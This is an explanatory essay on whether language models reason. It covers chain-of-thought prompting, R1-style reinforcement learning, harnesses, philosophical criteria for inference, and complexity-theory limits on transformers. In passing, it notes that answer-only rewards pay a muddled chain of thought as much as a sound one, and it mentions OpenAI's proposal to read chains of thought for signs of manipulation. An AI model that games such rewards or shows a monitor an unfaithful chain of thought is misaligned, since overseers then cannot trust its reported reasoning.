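# Whether generative AI models reason, and what the answer changes for forecasts, jobs, risk and law

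## How language models produce answers, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by choosing one token at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In 2025 and 2026, language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Researchers still disagree about whether the models reach such results by reasoning or produce text that only resembles reasoning.

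The term "generative models" also covers systems that make images, sound and video, but the dispute is mainly about language models. The distinction is not sharp, because many of the strongest language models also handle pictures and audio by converting them into tokens.

### From question to answer

This section uses a word problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

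Software first cuts the question into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of one common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a long list of numbers, learned in training, that one can think of as encoding the token's possible meanings.

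The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part computes a set of weights for each position over the tokens up to that point, then adds information from those tokens to the position's vector in proportion to the weights. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. In the apples problem, only attention can carry information about the 23, the 20 and the 6 to the position where the model produces the answer. The other part, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately.

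After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

One run of the network from the input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes. The network reuses stored results from earlier passes, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so the chosen token is the only new information from one pass that is available to the next.

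A model that has to answer the apples problem immediately must compute the total from the three numbers in a single forward pass. That pass has the same number of layers whether a problem takes two steps or ten.

Developers train the network to predict each token from the ones before it, using a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. This training sets the network's billions of parameters. Further training on instructions and human ratings turns the network into an assistant. Nobody writes rules of logic or arithmetic into it. Its internal computation is what happens in the activations during forward passes, as distinct from the text it writes. If that computation contains procedures for logic or arithmetic, they arose because they improved the network's predictions or, later, its rewards.

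### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was given an arithmetic question about a cafeteria's apples. When the prompt included a sample question with only its answer, the model gave 27, which is wrong. When the sample answer also showed its working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. This working is called a chain of thought. The model writes it before the answer, and it is fed back as input. This changes the computation because the intermediate result 3 becomes part of the input, and every extra token adds another forward pass.

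Eight worked examples in the prompt, with no retraining, raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%; small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning.

Wei and colleagues also tested two more mundane explanations on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% without a chain of thought and 14.3% with one. The first was that extra tokens help regardless of their content, but the model scored only 6.4% when it printed a row of dots in place of the steps. The second was that the worked examples just help the model retrieve relevant knowledge, in which case the steps should help as much when they come after the answer. In that order, the model scored 6.1%. The content and position of the steps therefore both mattered in this experiment,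 though later experiments on other models complicate the finding.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning, rather than only prompted, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The industry calls such systems reasoning models, though the name does not settle whether they reason. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time per problem. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary.

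OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI gave many, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary language model, set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it write 16 responses to each. A program then scored every response. Part of the reward was for a correct final answer (for code, passing a set of tests) and part for putting the chain of thought and the answer between the right markers. The training adjusts the model according to how each response did relative to the others in its group:

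advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring the format reward. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how much a single update can change the model. If only one response is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a correct response affects the update more when it is rare. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

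This is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Its responses grew longer and came to include checks, fresh starts and frequent uses of the word "wait", although the researchers had shown it no worked solutions at this stage. Its original training text presumably included examples of people working this way, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of this behaviour the rewards created and how much they brought out from what the model had already learned. The reward did not depend on the steps, so a muddled chain that ended in the right number earned as much as a sound one. R1-Zero's chains sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and when the company added a reward for keeping to one language in its next model, R1, performance fell slightly.

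### The software around the model

A finished product often combines a model with a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model memory, tools or checks. The harness can account for a good part of a score. In 2022, Wei and colleagues passed the equations in PaLM's chains of thought to a calculator program and gained another 1.7 points on GSM8K. On AIME, o1's score rose from 74% to 93% when software collected 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points when software selected which 50 attempts to submit for each problem, and would have scored 156 if the attempts had been chosen at random.

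Proof checkers are a stricter kind of tool. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a program verifies every step. A model that uses Lean can guess at proofs, because Lean rejects the wrong ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works with Lean, while the company's AlphaEvolve relies on scoring. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, other software grades them, and the best go back to the model for improvement. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, tied it in 36 and failed on 8.

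Harnesses, the software surrounding a model, make it harder to say what reasons, if anything does, because a result from a model and a checker together is evidence about the pair. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, two of the more careful critics of claims about AI reasoning, both name this software as one straightforward reason the best systems work.

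### A short history of the dispute

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical case its slogan. It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. Part of the case was empirical. Models of the time, such as Google's BERT, did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues, as researchers could show by removing the cues. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argued in principle that training text contains only the form of language, so a model that learns from it has no access to meaning, and readers supply the coherence themselves. New models can overturn the empirical claim, but test scores have no bearing on the argument from form, which may be why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments.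 Keller and Eisenmann answer a related argument, that a model which learns only to predict text can have nothing complicated inside. They point out that evolution rewards little more than staying alive and reproducing, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds.

A year later, the results of chain-of-thought prompting could support either side. Models did much better when they wrote out the steps, but they had first been shown examples of steps to imitate. With o1, "reasoning" became the name of a product category, and the name drew criticism. Quanta Magazine cites a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to demonstrate.

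In 2025 the evidence on whether models reason seemed to point both ways. A team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" of reasoning models on puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says those results are wrong and attributes them to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. That same summer, models won the olympiad gold medals, which even Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field, and Ernest Davis rated very highly. Mitchell's group then found that models were solving visual analogy puzzles through superficial shortcuts.

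Mathematical results in 2026 left less room for doubt about what the models can do. In May a general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September another of the company's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the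 next day.

Even before the last two of these results, none of the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed denied that reasoning models produce significant and accurate work, but they disagreed about how to explain it. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching, in which the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Bubeck holds that the model behind the May result "is reasoning like a human would", and invites doubters to read its chain of thought. They cannot read the original, because OpenAI has kept the raw text private and published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.

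### Performance, mechanism and the word "reasoning"

People in this dispute often fail to distinguish between whether models get the answers right, how they get them, and whether that process should be called "reasoning".

Performance is how often a model succeeds on a stated set of tasks, and measuring it requires only the tasks and a way of marking them. Studying the mechanism, the process by which the model arrives at an answer, requires other evidence, such as what happens when an experimenter rewords the problem, deletes half the chain of thought or alters activations inside the network. Whether that process counts as reasoning also depends on how reasoning is defined, and proposed definitions differ.

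How well a system performs, how it works and whether it thinks are separate questions. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by brute-force search. Its builders knew how it worked, but people could still argue about whether it had been thinking. Mitchell observes that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, uses statistical associations that seem to work although nobody knows what they are. So a gold medal does not show how a model reached its answers. A model that fails a puzzle may still reason in some cases, and Keller and Eisenmann fault the Apple team for this kind of inference from failure, arguing that cognitive abilities come in degrees.

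How a model produces its answers affects how well it handles problems no one has tried yet. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". A model that has learned the algorithm should cope with longer or more unusual cases, while one that relies on resemblance to its training examples may not, even if the two have the same score today.

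That is why the dispute matters outside research. Forecasters have to decide how far success on current tasks will carry over to future ones, and employers have to decide whether good results on a sample of work justify giving a model the rest. People who assess a model's risks would like to read its chain of thought for signs of manipulation. OpenAI proposed this use for o1, on the assumption that the text accurately reflects the process behind it. Legislators and courts must choose whether a rule should depend on what a system does or how it does it, and Mitchell has warned that describing language models as minds already affects how people write and apply the law.

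## What counts as reasoning

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "reasoning" in language models. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, looked at how influential papers use the word. One survey of the field calls reasoning a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions. It also describes reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, and divides it into formal reasoning, which follows rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and experience. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, define reasoning more briefly as drawing conclusions from existing information, which is arguably broad enough to include what a spreadsheet does. Under the definitions that mention thinking, one would have to settle whether a model thinks before asking whether it reasons.

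Drew McDermott, who complained about "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, proposed a remedy in a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine. A programmer should rename the UNDERSTAND routine G0034, then try to show that it performs any part of understanding. The same test can be applied to "reasoning model" and "chain of thought". In neutral terms, developers train a network to write a long text before its answer, and its answers improve. Anyone who claims that this process is reasoning then has to say which of its properties makes it so. The literature offers four main candidates, and each requires different evidence.

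### Good answers and the lookup table

The simplest criterion for reasoning is success at making inferences. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts a system as a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains in which people can reason. It concludes that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success by that measure. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several ways the models differ from human thinkers, but adds that the answer to whether they reason changes if we view reasoning purely as a functional process.

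The philosopher Ned Block gave a counterexample to views of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea that intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined a very large team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types sentence A, a machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can respond sensibly for the full hour whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

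Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, its list of conversations would have 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, which a single logically possible exception can refute. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

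Even if Block is right about the definition, his machine is a poor description of current models, as addition shows. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10^11 ordered pairs. Each sum takes about 21 bits to store, so the whole table would fill about two terabytes. A model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 20 gigabytes, about a hundredth of that, and has to fit everything else it can do into the same space. If such a model reliably adds six-digit numbers, it cannot be looking up the sums in a complete table. A table for eight-digit numbers would need ten thousand times as many entries. A programmer could compress such a table, but only by exploiting the regularities of addition, and a program that does this is computing sums.

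A model that gets addition problems right need not be using the method taught in schools. It might combine one rule of thumb for the last digit with another for the rough size of the total. The realistic worry is that models memorise a great deal and apply it to new prompts with shallow heuristics. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this worry and disputes it. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner introduce Block's lookup-table machine at the start of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and ask whether language models are approximate lookup tables. In the second part they conclude, with some qualifications, that the models do more than that. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is another hypothesis about the middle ground between lookup and reasoning.

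A model that solves problems whose answers no model could have stored must be computing something, but the computation may be a general method or a shortcut that happened to work on those problems.

### Invariance

One way to tell a method from a shortcut is to change the parts of a problem that should make no difference. Højer gives this idea a mathematical form. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context x (the text in the model's window) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Let t be a change that preserves the logic of the text, such as giving the people in a word problem new names. The model is approximately transformation-invariant if, for every such t,

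V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. The smaller ε is, the less the wording matters.

Suppose a prompt reads "Every box in the shed is red. This box is in the shed. Is it red?", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and "no" 0.02. We then replace the first sentence with the logically equivalent "There is no box in the shed that is not red", and the probabilities change to 0.90 and 0.10. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08, so ε for this model is at least 0.08.

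Højer's second measure, inferential invariance, concerns whether the model draws the right conclusion. Take a rule of logic such as modus ponens, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Whenever conclusion y follows from context x by the rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

The first wording of the shed problem requires a δ of at least 0.02, and the second requires at least 0.10. Højer wants the relation to hold under rewording too, so δ must be at least 0.10. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model answers "yes" to both wordings, and a test that only marks answers would not detect the difference between them.

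A model that answers "yes" to every question scores perfectly on both measures if every conclusion in the test follows, so a test must include some that do not. Rewording a question may also shift probability from "yes" to "correct", which raises ε even though the two answers mean the same thing.

The Markov framework cannot support the much stronger conclusion Højer draws from it, that language models are statistical pattern matchers and do not reason. A Markov process is memoryless only in the sense that its next state depends on nothing but its current one. For a language model, the current state is all the text in its window, including any chain of thought. A laptop running a theorem prover is also a Markov process. With 16 gigabytes of memory, it has about 2^(128 billion) possible states, and each one determines the next, so its transition probabilities are all zero or one. It can still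 produce proofs in which every step is valid. If being a Markov process ruled out reasoning in language models, it would also rule it out in the theorem prover and in any brain with a finite number of distinguishable states.

Højer's better argument is that training a model to predict the next token rewards it for matching its data, and nothing in that objective enforces logic. Chan and colleagues point out that a textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a model that has only learned to continue text may be doing what it was trained to do when it writes a wrong answer. They think this changes once developers train a model to follow instructions, because the training examples then show successful responses. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correctness directly, so it is misleading to describe today's reasoning models as only reproducing the statistics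 of a corpus. Højer is right that neither kind of training guarantees invariance, but we need experiments to find out how large ε and δ are in a particular model.

People are not invariant either. Højer refers to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who studied invariance as a requirement of rational choice. In their best-known experiment, from 1981, participants were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same options described as deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. The two results are 0.50 apart in Højer's measure, although they come from two groups of people rather than two responses from one system.

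People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which is called belief bias. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds fine to many people, but cats need water too, and the same form of argument would show that they are flowers. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, students accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not. Chan and colleagues cite work that found a similar effect of content in language models. If reasoning required perfect invariance, hardly anyone would reason, so it makes more sense to treat invariance as a matter of degree and to give people and models the same problems.

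### Intermediate results

Invariance is still a property of behaviour, and Block's programmers could have filled their list with answers that are perfectly consistent across rewordings. Block thought the machine lacked something internal, a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admitted he could not say much about what that richness consists of. He also thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they processed information very differently from us.

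A more specific proposal is that a reasoning system computes intermediate results and then uses them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives conditions that make this testable. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

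Take the problem of the cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The intermediate result is the 3 apples left after lunch. Call that quantity z, and let R be a pattern of activations inside the network. The information that R carries about z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If z could be any of eight equally likely numbers, H(z) is 3 bits. If R narrows the possibilities to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and R carries 2 bits of information about z.

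A pattern can carry information that the network doesn't use. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, which has no bearing on how anyone finds their way with it. To find out whether the network uses R, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the pattern that stands for 3 to the one that stands for 5. If the answer changes from 9 to 11, the network was using the intermediate result. If the answer remains 9, the pattern was a by-product or the network has another route to the answer.

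Using an intermediate result does not guarantee success. In another of Yetman's examples, someone who lines up a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using it. Likewise, a bad inference by a student is still an inference. Yetman argues that at least some of language models' behaviour depends on representations in this sense, but takes no position on whether those representations amount to thoughts.

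Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, think that the appearance of reasoning is misleading. They focus on inference to the best explanation, which means coming up with several hypotheses, comparing them and tentatively accepting the best. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and conclude that the battery is more likely. Floridi and colleagues think the model is only stringing together probable sentences about car trouble, and that it names the most likely cause because it has learned from people's explanations, which often end that way. They add that a model without tools cannot check its explanations against the world, and that it tends to offer one even when it should say that it does not know.

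The last two points are fair criticisms of a model working alone. The main argument is weaker. A network does choose its words by probability, but it might arrive at those probabilities by comparing the symptoms with each hypothesis or by reproducing a common phrase, and the printed answer could be identical. Floridi and colleagues' claim that models lack explicit representations of meaning or causality is empirical, and testing it requires interventions of the kind just described.

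They also consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests, and reply that the models may have seen many similar examples and may fail when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist. This reply has become harder to defend since OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, because no training text contained the answer. A sceptic can still say that the model recombined techniques it had seen, though mathematicians also do this.

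The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi makes a similar case in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). His team asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, whereas the people referred to facts, past events and experience. However, a justification is more output, and it does not show what produced the rating in either the models or the people.

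### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One could accept that a model computes and uses intermediate results but still deny that it reasons, since a pocket calculator does the same. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. Boghossian contrasts him with a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. In both cases one thought causes another, but only the first person has inferred anything.

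Boghossian explains the difference with what he calls the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) he adds that the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge is something a thinker can be responsible for doing well or badly. That rules out machines, because "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning". It also rules out animals, because he thinks they lack the necessary control over their thoughts. Boghossian says he is stipulating which sense of the word interests him. His exclusion of machines follows from that choice, not from an examination of how any machine works.

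The best-known objection goes back to a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose the premises are "P" and "if P then Q", and the thinker also believes that these premises support Q. If that belief acts as a third premise, the thinker must also believe that all three premises support Q, which adds a fourth, and so on without end. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, describe a second regress, about where the belief comes from. A detective who finds the butler's fingerprints on a weapon believes that they support the butler's guilt. She would ordinarily infer this, and that earlier inference would require another such belief.

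Boghossian has answers to both. He thinks the most basic takings come from intuition, a direct impression that if such premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. He also thinks a general state of mind can guide what we do without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left.

Another objection is that the condition excludes too much human thought. Boghossian describes a child playing hide-and-seek who sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different one. The child may not have the concept of one thing supporting another, and adults seldom think about support when they make quick, everyday inferences. Boghossian replies that adults tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions. Others would give up the condition. Wright (2012) thinks this is the right response to the regress,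 and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. McHugh and Way prefer a weaker requirement, that a reasoner treats the premises as if they supported the conclusion, which requires no thoughts about support.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role in the system. If a thinker can tacitly take P to support Q, a functionalist can say that this means being in a state that leads the thinker from P to Q, makes them reconsider Q on learning that P is false, and leads them to mention P when asked why they believe Q. A language model could have such a state, and researchers could look for it.

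Block's lookup machine is not a counterexample to this view, because it has no inner states with those roles. More relevant are his separate doubts about functionalism, for which he imagines a body controlled by a crew of tiny people who simulate a human mind's functional organisation. Anyone who is sure that this creature has no mind will probably also deny that a language model has one, whatever researchers find inside it.

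Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, defend a position between these. They argue that if language models think at all, they only associate, like the depressive. They distinguish inference, which giving someone a reason can change, from association, which only certain non-rational interventions can change. They hold that a model's transitions respond only to such interventions.

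A critic could point out that a user can often change a model's conclusion by correcting a premise in the prompt, without retraining the model. Whether the model is then responding to a reason is very close to the original question. Not everyone accepts the distinction between inference and association, either. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss Buckner's theory that inference is a refined form of association. Buckner's example is a lioness who has learned that giraffes, normally dangerous, are safe to hunt when they are stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, even a purely associative model might make inferences.

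### Four standards

Researchers can ask which of the standards below a model satisfies, and the answer may differ from one standard to another, but no experiment will decide which standard deserves the word "reasoning". A theorem prover does well on the first three within its own formal language, though Boghossian would say that it fails the fourth. A person may satisfy the fourth and still fail the second when a problem is misleadingly worded.

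1. **Right answers on new problems.** The system solves problems whose answers it could not have stored. The evidence is its measured performance on fresh problems.
2. **Invariance.** The system gives the same answer when a problem changes in ways that do not affect its logic. The evidence is the size of ε and δ, or simpler counts of changed answers, preferably alongside human results on the same problems.
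3. **Intermediate results that the system computes and then uses.** The evidence comes from interventions that alter such a result and check whether the answer changes to match.
4. **Accepting a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it.** For a functionalist, the evidence is whether the system has states with the right causal role, for instance ones that make it withdraw a conclusion when a premise fails. For those who also require responsibility or awareness, results of that kind are not enough.

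## What theory says these models can compute

The apples problem takes two steps, and a network with dozens of layers has room for both in one forward pass. Theorists have studied what happens as problems get longer. Their results concern the transformer, the standard design with alternating attention and feed-forward parts, and describe what it could do with the best possible parameters. A single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, if a widely believed conjecture is true, and a chain of thought removes the limit.

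### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt lists six pointers, A→D, B→F, C→A, D→B, E→C and F→E, and asks where you end up if you start at C and follow four of them. The route is C, A, D, B, F, so the answer is F.

A model that has to answer immediately must find F in one forward pass. The simplest method uses one layer per pointer. At the final position, attention finds the entry for C and copies A into the position's vector. The next layer finds the entry for A and copies D, and so on. Four pointers take four layers, and a network of 100 layers can follow at most 100 pointers this way.

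Doubling is much faster. In the first layer, the model looks up the entry that each entry points to. C points to A and A points to D, so C's entry now records that two pointers lead to D. D's entry likewise records that two pointers lead to F. In the second layer, the model combines these results and records that four pointers lead from C to F. Each further layer doubles the distance, so following 1,024 pointers takes ten layers. (The prompt needs some spare tokens after the list to hold these results, because attention only works backwards and A's entry comes before D's.) A model can therefore take more steps than it has layers. Still, with a fixed number of layers, neither method works for chains of every length.

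With a chain of thought, the model can write "C→A", "A→D", "D→B" and "B→F" on separate lines. For each line, it finds the entry for the last letter it wrote and copies the letter that entry points to. Every line requires the same small task, so a network with a few layers could follow 1,000 pointers by writing 1,000 lines.

### The limit on a single pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves a precise limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. Every problem it can solve that way belongs to a class called TC0, provided the number of bits it uses for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A threshold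 gate takes in many zeros and ones and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are ones.

Attention multiplies, adds and divides numbers for all positions at once, and threshold circuits can do each of these operations in a few layers. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can therefore simulate a network with a fixed number of layers.

TC0 includes many problems, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. The problems that seem to lie outside it are ones where each step depends on the last. The usual example amounts to a shell game with five cups. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. The order of the swaps matters. A ball in position 1 ends up in position 3 if the cups in positions 1 and 2 swap first and then those in 2 and 3, but in position 2 if the swaps happen in the reverse order.

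In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup game is among the hardest problems in the class NC1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 contained the five-cup game, it would contain all of NC1. With four cups or fewer, the game breaks down into a fixed number of counting stages, so it is in TC0.

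Another example is directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether you can get from one place to another along a network of one-way streets. It is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains NC1.

Both examples depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Most theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Such proofs are hard to find because they have to rule out every possible circuit. Lance Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the question of P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. A proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some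 problem in NP.

Conjectures about complexity have also become less secure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this lowered his confidence that P≠NP from 97% to 95%, and that it rose to 96% after both companies proved VP≠VNP, a related algebraic conjecture. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's results from October, including a proof that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with logarithmic memory, which concerns classes between NC1 and NL. None of this settles whether TC0 equals NC1, but anyone who claims that a forward pass "cannot" track five cups should mention that this depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

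In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if its vectors grow with some power of the input's length. The power is tiny when there are many layers, so the result barely constrains today's largest models.

### Parity

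With two cups, the shell game is the parity problem. Each 1 in a string of bits swaps the cups and each 0 leaves them alone, so the ball ends up in the other position if the number of 1s is odd. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, repeats a common claim that a constant-depth transformer cannot solve parity. It cites Merrill and Sabharwal, but parity lies in TC0, so their theorem does not exclude it.

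A small circuit shows why. Let T_k be a gate that outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones. Then

parity = T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

The string 10110 has three 1s, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means the count is odd. A fourth 1 would change the sum to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which means the count is even. The T gates all run in parallel and one more gate combines their outputs, so two layers are enough for a string of any length. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity perfectly.

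Trained transformers still do badly at computing parity, particularly on strings longer than those in their training data. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin argued that the difficulty lies in learning. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, and they proved that transformers this sensitive to every part of a long input occupy isolated points in the space of possible parameters, which training is unlikely to find.

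The common claim is correct under a stricter assumption. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that if the number of bits in a transformer's numbers stays fixed as the input grows, a single pass stays within AC0, a smaller class known to exclude parity. Real models do use numbers of fixed size, but they also have a maximum input length, so both assumptions are idealisations.

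### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that the benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length, n.

If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, which means about ten tokens for an input of 1,000, the model gains little. Counting the possible chains shows why. With a vocabulary of V tokens and c log₂ n steps, their number is

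V^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ V)

This number is a fixed power of n, so a threshold circuit can have enough gates to check every possible chain at once. For each chain, it tests whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point. If the model always picks its most probable token, exactly one chain passes. The circuit reads the answer from that chain, so the problem was already in TC0.

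If the number of tokens the model writes grows in proportion to n, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input. That includes the five-cup game, because the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no single pass can track the ball in games of every length.

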